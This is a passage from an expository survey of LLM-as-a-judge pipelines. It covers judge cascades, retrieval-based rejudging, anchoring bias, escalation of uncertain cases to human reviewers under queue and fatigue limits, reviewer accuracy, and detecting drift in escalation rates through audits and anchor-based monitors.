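Li and colleagues compare each cascade with its own fallback judge, while Rao and Callison-Burch compare it with the best single judge available. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement. On Li and colleagues' full set of 4,850 cases, the cascade from Jev to GPT-6 was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 alone. A cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 was right 91.2% of the time, 0.1 points above GPT-5.6 alone, at about 17% of GPT-6's cost. By Rao and Callison-Burch's standard, too, that cascade saves a lot of money but adds almost no accuracy.

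The tasks also differ in how much a second judge can correct. On JudgeBench, a reasoning model can often work out which answer is correct, and GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong. On graded criteria, the judge has to choose the level that human raters chose, and Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, a judge that has never seen those conventions can't recover them by reasoning more. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on criteria with several raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings.

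Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test a flagship model such as GPT-6 as a fallback judge, and a stronger fallback might correct more errors. But when they used more expensive models as fallbacks, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.7 points, which suggests the improvement would be small on these criteria.

The 96.0% also covers only Jev's most confident errors, whereas the 60 corrections out of 75 cover all its JudgeBench errors. The studies agree more closely when confidence is similar. In Li and colleagues' data, GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 cases where Jev's confidence was 1. Where Jev's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 cases that Jev got wrong.

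The support company can test which pattern applies by running a second model on a few hundred labelled replies and counting how many of the first judge's low-confidence errors it corrects. If staff follow an unwritten rule that "purchase" means the date of payment, both models may get the same replies wrong. Writing the rule into the policy would then help more than adding a second model.

### Fetching evidence and judging again

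A stronger model can't settle the kettle reply either, because it receives the same input, with no approval record. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by Badshah and colleagues, instead gives the same model more evidence. Its judge of factual answers, introduced in the previous section, works in three steps.

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. The pipeline measures its uncertainty from the token probabilities at the verdict, and accepts the verdict if the uncertainty is below a first threshold.
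2. Otherwise, the pipeline searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and asks for a new verdict. It accepts this verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and the pipeline marks the case for human review.

The researchers choose both thresholds using labelled cases on which they have run both steps. The guarantee works as it does with a single threshold. For a fixed pair of thresholds, each case's scores determine whether the pipeline accepts a verdict and from which step. The accepted verdicts therefore behave like independent draws with one overall error rate, and the exact upper bound applies to that rate. As explained in the previous section, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their main results, because they searched many pairs of thresholds without correcting for the search.

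The table shows coverage with an error limit of 20%, for judges of answers written by Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Judge | Memory only | Memory, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 100% |
| NQ-Open (Google queries) | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 85% |
| PopQA (less-known subjects) | Qwen3-4B | 4% | 100% |

Coverage of 100% means the average error rate was within the limit even when the judge decided every case. Search helped less with answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the best judge reached only 53% coverage on HotpotQA. Most of the gains in the table disappear under a stricter limit of 5%, at which no judge covered more than 2% of the HotpotQA cases or 21% of the TriviaQA cases.

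The method can also search more often than it needs to. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B could have decided 87% of cases from memory within the limit, but the chosen thresholds let it decide only 45% that way. The researchers chose the pair of thresholds with the highest coverage and didn't consider the price of a search. An operator who pays for each search could choose the pair with the fewest searches that still reaches the required coverage.

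In 14% to 29% of cases, the judge was less certain after searching for more evidence, so the second step needs its own threshold. For the kettle reply, the useful search is a lookup in the company's approval records. If the lookup finds nothing, the supervisor may have refused the refund or approved it without recording it. The prompt has to specify which of these an empty result means, or the judge will have to guess.

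Judges can also rely too heavily on an incomplete record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that checked whether documents were current. Given a record with gaps, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these problems again, but their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to ignoring it. The test used only 24 pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If some supervisors approve refunds by phone, the company should probably fix its records before it relies on a lookup.

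### Should the second judge see the first verdict?

Li and colleagues hid Jev's verdict from GPT-6, the second judge. Showing it would give GPT-6 more information, but would also make its errors depend more on Jev's. They didn't test showing it.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured the effect on a task close to the support example. An older model had labelled messages from marketing campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. GPT-4.1 then judged 222 messages that the older model had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. Even without the label, it gave the same wrong answer 65.8% of the time, so hiding the first verdict leaves many shared errors in place.

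The researchers also showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for 219 messages that the older model had judged correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 17 of its 167 correct verdicts changed to the wrong label shown. A warning to disregard earlier scores removed this drop. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary in a separate test, neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of an earlier low score.

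All the labels in these tests were wrong, so the tests exaggerate the harm of showing labels to the second judge. In the invented sample at the start of this section, the first judge is right on 144 of the 200 escalated replies, and seeing a correct verdict might help the second judge. But the second judge improves on the first only when it overturns wrong verdicts, and in the tests it did so about half as often when it saw them. Hiding the first verdict takes no extra work, so it is the better default until an operator has tested both versions on its own cases.

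Hiding the verdict may not be enough if the first stage also gathered the evidence. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, an agent collects evidence, and a judge decides whether to flag the transaction. When the researchers changed only the score, from 0.10 to 0.90, the pipeline's usual judge, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its verdict on 96% to 100% of cases. The judge was partly following instructions, because its prompt said to match the verdict to the risk level. With a neutral prompt, it still changed its verdict on 43% to 57% of cases.

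The researchers then hid the score from the judge. They could still tell high-scoring transactions from low-scoring ones, with an AUROC of 0.80, using features of the evidence such as the number of lookups the agent had made. The agent had seen the score while gathering the evidence, and the score had affected how it searched. The judges also still performed poorly with the score hidden. Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 120 test cases. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, the pipeline sent all eight illicit transactions to a person, but also 73% of the legitimate controls.

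The same leak could occur in the support pipeline if the first judge wrote the search queries or summarised the case for the second. A judge that leaned towards "violates" might search only for evidence of a missing approval. Code can avoid this by fetching the same records for every escalated refund promise, whatever the first verdict was, and giving the second judge the original reply and policy instead of a summary.

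## What changes when escalated cases go to people?

A review team usually can't take on hundreds of extra replies at short notice, as a model can. Suppose there are 10,000 replies a day and each review takes four minutes. An escalation rate of 5% sends 500 replies to people, which is about 33 hours of work. A rate of 8% sends 800, or about 53 hours. If each person spends six hours a day on reviews, the company needs six reviewers at 5% and nine at 8%. The earlier example with a 20% escalation rate would need 23.

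If the company has enough staff to review 5% of replies and the escalation rate rises to 8%, the queue grows by 300 replies a day. After five days it holds 1,500 replies, which is three days' work, so a newly escalated reply waits that long before anyone reads it.

### Why a full queue changes the best threshold

Chow's rule calls for fewer escalations when a queue makes each review more expensive. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best policy for this situation. In their model, time passes in rounds, with at most one new case in each. A wrong verdict costs $c_e$, a review has a fixed cost, and every case in the queue adds a holding cost in each round. The best policy escalates a case when

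$$c_e\,(1-h) > M(b),$$

where $h$ is the chance that the verdict is right, $b$ is the number of cases already waiting, and $M(b)$ is the full cost of adding one more, including the delay to later cases. The threshold is therefore $1-M(b)/c_e$, which falls as the queue grows.

In their experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the reviewers finish a case in 35% of rounds. With no waiting, the threshold would be 0.75. The calculation is simplest in the last round, when no later cases can arrive:

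$$M(b)=0.25+0.03\times\frac{b+0.65}{0.35}.$$

This gives a threshold of 0.69 with an empty queue, 0.52 with two cases waiting and 0.44 with three. A judge choosing between two labels always has a confidence of at least 0.50 in its choice, so at these costs it should escalate nothing once three cases are waiting. The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that every case takes them the same time on average. Less accurate reviewers would lower the threshold further.

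### A fixed cut-off or a fixed number of cases

A company can escalate every reply below a fixed confidence threshold, or a fixed number of the least certain replies each day. The table uses invented figures to compare the two methods for a team that can review 500 replies a day.

| Day | Replies below 0.80 | Cut-off at 0.80 | The 500 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 300 | 300 reviews, with time left over | 500 reviews, 200 of them above 0.80 |
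| Ordinary | 500 | 500 reviews | 500 reviews |
| Sale | 800 | 500 reviews, 300 replies left waiting | 500 reviews, with the judge deciding the other 300 |

On the day of the sale, the cut-off leaves 300 replies waiting because they arrived late, and some may be among the most doubtful. The fixed number instead leaves the judge to decide the 300 on which it is most confident. On the quiet day, the fixed number sends reviewers extra verdicts that are probably right. With the earlier penalties of 5 for an error and 1 for a review, those extra reviews add more in penalties than they prevent, unless the reviewers would otherwise be idle.

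A company can combine the two by escalating the least certain replies first, up to 500 a day, and none with confidence above 0.80. It has to collect replies before it can rank them, so it would probably do this hourly rather than daily. A fixed number also keeps the escalation rate constant when cases get harder, so to notice the change, the company should track the confidence of the last reply that fits within the limit.

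*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) compares similar rules in a simulation of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A model scores each transfer and sends suspicious ones to analysts. If no analyst reviews one within 30 minutes, or 60 at night, it goes through. The table shows the share of fraud victims' money lost under each rule.

| Rule | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
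| No intervention | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Cut-off with an hourly limit on alerts | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| Fixed cut-off, with the highest scores blocked automatically | 12.1% | 32.0% |
| Cut-off that rises with the queue | 22.1% | 31.4% |

With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired before anyone looked at them, compared with 12% for the rule that responds to the queue. The fixed rule did best with six analysts because it blocked the most suspicious transfers without review. The other rules couldn't do this, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of how cases are chosen for review. It does show that a rule can lose its advantage when the team shrinks.

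Matching staff to demand made a larger difference. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours around the daily pattern of transfers, instead of spreading them evenly, reduced the share of the fixed rule's alerts that expired from 52% to 2%. A support team could make this change without changing its judge. The exact figures depend on assumed review times and analyst accuracy.

Both ways of choosing cases also work only if the scores vary. When Zeimarani and colleagues made the fraud model less accurate, so many transfers had the maximum score that raising the cut-off no longer shortened the queue, and 99% of the alerts expired. A support judge that gives thousands of replies the same score of 0.95 would cause a similar problem.

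### Sharing cases among reviewers

Reviewers also have different strengths. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, criticise learning to defer because it picks the best decision-maker for each case separately. If one fraud analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the method sends that analyst every case. They also warn against training the classifier to specialise in cases it won't defer, because it then does badly on the other cases if reviewers become unavailable.

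Suppose Ana and Ben can each review one more reply. Ana has a 95% chance of being right about a refund promise and 90% about a delivery promise. Ben's chances are 60% and 85%. Ana is better at both, but giving her the refund promise and Ben the delivery promise produces an expected 1.80 correct verdicts, compared with 1.50 for the reverse. A system that assigns each reply on arrival to the best available reviewer would produce the worse assignment whenever the delivery promise came first.

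Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve this assignment problem for a whole batch of cases with a system called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance that an automatic verdict is right, and another estimates the chance that each analyst is right. A solver then chooses the assignment with the most expected right verdicts:

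$$\max_{A}\sum_{i}\sum_{a} p_{i,a}\,A_{i,a},\qquad \sum_a A_{i,a}=1,\qquad \sum_i A_{i,j}\le H_{b,j}.$$

Here $p_{i,a}$ is the estimated chance that option $a$ gets case $i$ right, and $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if the solver chooses that option for the case. The options are the automatic labels and the analysts. Each case gets exactly one option, and analyst $j$ gets at most $H_{b,j}$ cases in batch $b$. The limits apply only when the system assigns cases, so a manager can change them every day without retraining.

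During training, DeCCaF weights each example by the cost of getting it wrong. In the main fraud setting, wrongly rejecting a legitimate customer costs 0.057 times as much as missing a fraud. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas many earlier methods needed every analyst's. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

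The analysts are simulated because suitable real data are scarce. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, found only two public datasets with enough information about individual people, one with 4,374 X-rays and the other with 1,471 tweets. They therefore built a dataset of applications for bank accounts with decisions by 50 artificial analysts. Each decision starts from the correct label and flips it with a probability that depends on the application:

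$$P(\text{false alarm})=\sigma(\beta_0-\alpha z),\qquad P(\text{missed fraud})=\sigma(\beta_1+\alpha z).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $z$ is a weighted sum of the application's details and the fraud model's score. The values of $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$ differ between analysts. Some analysts follow the model's score closely, and others are more likely to reject older customers unfairly. The dataset also includes 300 test scenarios, which specify how many cases each analyst can take and who is absent.

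These analysts are more varied than those in most earlier simulations, but their errors depend on information that is also available to the models. A real support reviewer might phone the supervisor about the kettle refund and learn something the models had no access to. DeCCaF was also trained on cases assigned to analysts at random. If a company has always given its hardest cases to Ana, her record may look worse than Ben's, and a system that doesn't fully account for difficulty could wrongly conclude that she is less accurate.

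### Learning only from the cases people review

An operator can use reviewers' decisions to find out how often the judge is right at each confidence level, but only for escalated cases. Those decisions also arrive late when there is a queue. With 1,500 replies waiting, the company learns on Thursday whether Monday's verdicts were right.

Suppose the judge is right on 70% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.85, and reviewers see three of them. The chance that all three are right is 34%. If they are, a system that relies on the plain average would estimate 100% accuracy, accept every later verdict at that confidence, and never get the labels that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. In their setting with 100,000 cases, three right verdicts in a row give a lower estimate of only about 1%, and it takes 39 in a row to raise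 it above 69%. Until then, the system tends to keep escalating cases at that confidence unless the queue is too long.

They tested this with small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, using a simulated queue and simulated reviewers. They measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. Agreement helped predict whether answers were correct in mathematics but not in medicine, where the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On the medical questions, a policy that used the agreement scores without adjustment had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning method. A less cautious version of their method did better than the original in every test, so the original probably escalates more than necessary. Checking a random sample of accepted verdicts would also provide the missing labels.

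### How accurate are people on deferred cases?

People may find the escalated cases hard too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras. On a broad set of images, individual volunteers correctly judged whether an animal was present about 96% of the time. The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed them 80 of the images on which a model had deferred. Without any information from the model, these people were right only 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

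Some of this drop may reflect the participants' inexperience, since different people labelled the broad set. The researchers also chose the images so that the model was wrong on half of them, but that explains little of the drop, because adjusting for the model's actual error rate on deferred images still gives an accuracy of only about 60%. These participants erred 42% of the time. With penalties of 5 for an error and 1 for a review, escalating to a reviewer who errs more than 30% of the time has a higher average penalty than the 2.50 from flipping a coin.

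People's accuracy also depended on what they were shown with each image. It rose to 61.9% when they saw only that the model had deferred, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Showing the model's verdict reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average, because the harm from wrong verdicts outweighed the small benefit of correct ones. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its verdict were right on 41.9% of images, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

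Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a drawback to announcing a deferral. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, which can have up to three causes, each with its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that estimated the chance of each cause. For half the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong estimates and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table shows the results when the AI's estimate was wrong or withheld.

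| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's mostly wrong estimates | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the estimates brought unneeded treatments back to their earlier level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but these groups also differed in other ways. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so the order may also have affected the results.

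In the wildlife experiment, the model gave no other verdicts on an image, whereas the clinicians still saw the AI's estimates for the other conditions. A support reviewer could be in the clinicians' position if the judge marks nine policy rules "complies" and defers on the refund rule. The reviewer may assume the blank rule is fine too and miss a violation. A form that requires an explicit answer on the refund rule might prevent this, and the company could test it on replies with known labels.

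Both experiments suggest hiding the judge's verdict on an escalated case until the reviewer has decided. The wildlife images are stronger evidence for this because the model was right on half of them. In the medical study, almost all the estimates in question were wrong, so showing them was bound to look harmful.

### Attention over a long shift

In these experiments, the wildlife participants worked for only 20 to 30 minutes and the clinicians for about 20. A support reviewer who spends four minutes on each reply handles 90 in six hours, and their accuracy may fall during that time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates this by making the chance that a person is right depend on how much work they have already done. The system takes this into account when it chooses between the person and the model, and it must keep human work within a budget.

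Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of the first 60 replies and 80% of the next 30. After the 60th reply, a model verdict with an 85% chance of being right should not be escalated, even if reviews are free. The threshold for escalation should therefore fall as reviewers tire, just as it does when the queue grows. A company can measure how much reviewers' accuracy declines by mixing replies with known labels into the queue at different times of day.

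### Why the escalation rate isn't enough

A low escalation rate can mean that the judge is good or that it is overconfident. If $c$ is coverage, $a$ is the accuracy of accepted verdicts and $a_h$ is the reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases, the share of all cases that end with the right verdict is

$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h.$$

Suppose two judges each escalate 5% of cases to reviewers who are right 90% of the time. If the first judge's accepted verdicts are 98% accurate, $R$ is 97.6%. If the second judge's are 90% accurate, $R$ is 90%.

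In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this formula to decide whether an AI system is fit for deployment. They tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. They chose each system's confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system and its reviewers together needed a lower confidence bound on accuracy of at least 76%. They assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of escalated cases. The table shows five of the systems.

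| System | Accuracy alone | Cases reviewed | Accuracy with review | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none is enough |

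GLM-5.2 had the lowest escalation rate of the 16 systems and was the only one that failed to qualify. It accepted so many wrong verdicts that it would have failed even with perfect reviewers. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews because its confidence was a less reliable guide to its errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person. Its stated confidence took only five values, and no threshold short of full review met the target on the first half of the cases.

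The last column shows how much each result depends on the reviewers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Luna escalated similar shares of cases, but GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies only if reviewers are right at least 89% of the time. Nobody measured the reviewers' accuracy in this study. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues were right on 62% of decisions without AI. If reviewers did no better here, none of the 16 systems would qualify. The 62% figure doesn't predict reviewers' accuracy here, because treating a patient is a different task from auditing a record, but it suggests that 90% is a generous assumption for difficult cases.

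### What an escalation record should contain

An escalation record has to help the reviewer decide and let the company check the system later. The reviewer doesn't need to see every field. The table lists the fields that seem most useful and the evidence for each.

| Field | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reply, policy and supervisor's approval record | give the reviewer the facts needed to decide | extra evidence helped model judges in earlier tests; these experiments didn't test it with people |
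| Notice that the judge deferred | encourage a careful look | mixed: Bondi and colleagues found higher accuracy, Jabbour and colleagues more missed treatments |
| Judge's verdict, hidden until the reviewer decides | compare the two decisions without influencing the reviewer | both experiments support hiding it |
| Confidence, and the threshold at the time | learn how accurate each confidence level is | Saketos and colleagues, with real model answers and a simulated queue |
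| Queue length, and times of escalation and decision | adjust the threshold and staffing | simulations by Saketos and colleagues and Zeimarani and colleagues |
| Reviewer, and number of cases already reviewed that day | match cases to reviewers and detect tiredness | simulations only |
| Judge's reason for escalating | send the case to the right person | weak: models often gave the wrong reason in earlier tests |
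| Versions of the judge, prompt and policy | show which system produced the result | a design proposal by Chatrath and colleagues, who didn't test its benefits |
| Correct verdict, once known | measure the accuracy of the judge and the reviewers | needed to calculate $R$ |

Chatrath and colleagues store measured results separately from assumptions such as the reviewers' accuracy. The company can recalculate from the saved records if it later changes its accuracy target, but it has to run the cases again if it changes the model. They also record which cases belong together, because three replies to the same customer about one kettle aren't three independent tests.

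To measure how accurate its reviewers are, the company could have a second person, with full access to the approval records, recheck 100 randomly chosen escalated replies without seeing the first decision. Automatically counting the first reviewer's decision as correct would make reviewers appear to be always right. If the first reviewers were right on 90 of the 100, the lower 95% confidence bound on their accuracy would be about 84%. That is above the 80.5% required for GPT-5.4 in the clinical test, but below the 89% required for GPT-5.6-Luna.

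## Why do escalation rates drift, and how can the cause be found?

A company that hires reviewers for an escalation rate of 20% will have too few if the rate rises to 28%. The judge may have become less certain, customers may be sending harder cases, or somebody may have edited the prompt. These causes call for different responses, but the total rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### Splitting the rate by case type

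Let $w_k$ be the share of cases that belong to type $k$, and $e_k$ the escalation rate for that type. The total rate is

$$e=\sum_k w_k\,e_k.$$

The total escalation rate can therefore change even when the judge hasn't. In the earlier cascade from Jev to GPT-6, Li and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.9, and the pipeline escalated 24.8% of RewardBench pairs and 64.8% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. RewardBench supplied 83% of the pairs, so the total rate was 0.83 × 24.8% + 0.17 × 64.8%, or about 32%. With equal numbers of pairs from each benchmark, it would be 45%, which means about 1,300 more escalations a day at 10,000 cases a day.

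The move to an equal mix would also raise selective risk, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, from about 2.0% to 2.9%. The published accuracy and share of errors escalated imply that about 1.7% of Jev's accepted verdicts were wrong on RewardBench and 5.3% on JudgeBench, though the JudgeBench figure is based on only about five errors.

Usually the mix and the rates change together. An operator can separate their effects with

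$$\Delta e=\sum_k \bar e_k\,\Delta w_k+\sum_k \bar w_k\,\Delta e_k,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change between two periods and a bar marks the average of the two. Suppose the mix goes from 83/17 to 70/30, while the two escalation rates rise from 24.8% to 30% and from 64.8% to 66%. The total rises by 9.2 percentage points, from 31.6% to 40.8%. The changed mix accounts for 4.9 points and the higher rates within each type for 4.3.

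The company should assign types with code, for example by checking whether a reply mentions a refund, because if the judge assigns them, a new judge version could change the apparent mix. A type can become harder to judge without changing its share, such as when more refund promises involve several partial refunds, so a higher escalation rate within a type doesn't prove that the judge changed.

### Other causes

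To find out whether the judge changed, the company can store a few hundred old replies with their policy, records and human labels, and have the current judge label them again. The table shows what to look for.

| What changed | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | a sale leads to more refund promises | the shares of types change, but the rates within types don't |
| Judged system | a new drafting model makes vaguer promises | rates within types change on new replies, but not on stored ones |
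| Judge version | the vendor replaces the model behind the same name | confidence changes on stored replies, with the same prompt |
| Prompt or label list | a developer adds "cannot tell" | confidence changes on stored replies, and changes back with the old prompt |
| Policy | the refund limit drops from 30 days to 14 | results change only for the refund rule, whose old labels are now out of date |
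| Human standards | reviewers start to count "we'll look into a refund" as a promise | people label the stored replies differently |

A change in human standards doesn't affect the escalation rate straight away, because the judge and the threshold stay the same. It first changes the measured error rate, and then changes the threshold when the company next recalibrates.

The prompt can change without anyone at the company editing it. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, a Gemini judge labeled the same answers differently a day later. The likely cause was a command-line program that had updated itself and started inserting about 520 extra tokens before the researchers' prompt. Logging the number of input tokens in each call would reveal this kind of change.

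### How much does a new model version change?

Three studies gave old and new versions of a judge the same cases. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had models review machine-learning papers submitted to a conference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used Brazilian school essays marked out of 1,000. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used research proposals and measured changes in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

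| Study | Change of judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guo | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | share of papers rated for acceptance falls by 52 points |
| Guo | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | share falls by 53 points |
| Sunkavalli | Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | average mark rises by 45 |
| Sunkavalli | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | average mark falls by 133 |
| Sunkavalli | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | average mark falls by 19 |
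| Sunkavalli | Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | average mark rises by 125 |
| Sunkavalli | Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | average mark falls by 71 |
| Zhang and Yang | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | scores rise by 0.33 SD |
| Zhang and Yang | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | scores fall by 0.73 SD |
| Zhang and Yang | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of scores have the same value |

Newer versions aren't reliably stricter or more lenient. None of these studies measured escalation rates, but for any threshold on such scores, the share of cases escalated would change after switching versions.

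Random variation doesn't explain Guo's results. Running the same version again moved at most five of 24 papers across the acceptance threshold, some up and some down, while the version changes moved papers only down. Even when told that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6 rated 92% of a smaller sample for acceptance and Opus 5.5 rated 12%. The order of the papers changed less. On 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 points. If confidence scores behave the same way, a pipeline that escalates the 500 least certain replies should be less sensitive to a new version than one with a fixed cut-off.

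Zhang and Yang classify score changes by how an operator can repair them. If all scores move by about the same amount, recalibrating on labelled cases is enough. If the ranking of cases changes, no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order, so the operator has to judge the cases again or keep the old version. If most cases get the same score, as with Mistral, no threshold can separate them, so the operator shouldn't use the new version. Mistral's written lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones, so only the conversion into a number had failed. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores.

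Checking for these problems takes about 200 calls on a small set of labelled cases. When GPT-5.4 was replaced with GPT-5.5, the check correctly showed that recalibration was needed but underestimated the shift. The two versions put 12.5% of proposals in the small set on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% in a larger set. Recalibration reduced the disagreement in the larger set to 19%.

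A smaller check can detect a change in the average. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes with a probability of at least 86%. The 19-point change would need about 100 essays.

### A steady rate can hide more errors

An escalation rate can stay the same when two changes offset each other. In the invented figures below, refund promises double between March and June, which should raise the rate, but a new judge version is also more confident, which lowers it.

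| Month | Type | Replies per day | Escalated | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Routine | 9,000 | 1,440 | 7,560 | 151 |
| March | Refund promises | 1,000 | 560 | 440 | 88 |
| June | Routine | 8,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 210 |
| June | Refund promises | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

The pipeline escalates 2,000 replies a day in both months, but the wrong verdicts it accepts rise from 239 to 460, and selective risk rises from 3.0% to about 5.8%.

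*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested image models for Earth observation on increasingly altered data. Setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence normally raises accuracy on the rest. As the alterations became more severe, this gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative. The rate stayed at 10%, but the models were making more of their errors with high confidence. The size of the effect may not carry over from image models to judges.

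### Auditing accepted verdicts

Reviewers who see only escalated replies could correct all 2,000 of them every day without learning that errors among the other 8,000 had nearly doubled. Recalibrating on the reviewers' labels wouldn't reveal this either, because none of those labels cover the confident verdicts that weren't escalated.

The remedy is a random audit of accepted verdicts. The number of audited replies determines how small a change the company is likely to notice. For example, the company might want an alarm if selective risk rises from its normal 3% to 6%.

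| Replies audited | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 3% | Chance of an alarm at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 300 | 15 | 4% | 80% |

Auditing 300 replies at four minutes each takes 20 hours. Spread over a week, that is about 43 replies a day. The auditors need access to the approval records, as do the people who label the calibration sample.

In March, refund promises are 5.5% of accepted replies, so a random audit of 300 would include only about 17. The company could instead audit 150 refund promises and 150 other replies, then weight the results by each type's share of accepted replies. With June's figures, the weighted result is 0.875 × 3% + 0.125 × 25%, or about 5.8%.

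Audits can still be slow to detect small changes. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated monitoring a system that sorts users' requests by purpose. The monitor obtained labels for 5% of the requests. When they turned 2.5% of the system's confident correct predictions into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

Checking more often with an ordinary test also produces more false alarms. If the company runs the 300-reply audit every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 87%.

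### Did the judge change, or the system it judges?

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor that controls false alarms however often the operator checks it, and that also helps find the cause of an alarm. A strong judge scores a sample of an AI product's outputs, and a main alarm goes off when their quality appears to fall. That could mean the product got worse or the judge got stricter. To tell which, the monitor keeps anchors, which are stored cases with fixed human labels. After every few new outputs, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor records the gap between that score and the human label. A worse product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the average gap must come from the judge.

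The anchor alarm works like a series of bets that the gap has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

$$1+\lambda\,(q_0-g),$$

where $g$ is the new gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $q_0$ is its average under the original judge, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the result. This version bets that the judge has become stricter, and another with the sign reversed bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the monitor can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that its wealth ever reaches 100 to 1%. The operator can look after every result and stop at any time without raising that chance, which is what it means for a test to be valid at any stopping time.

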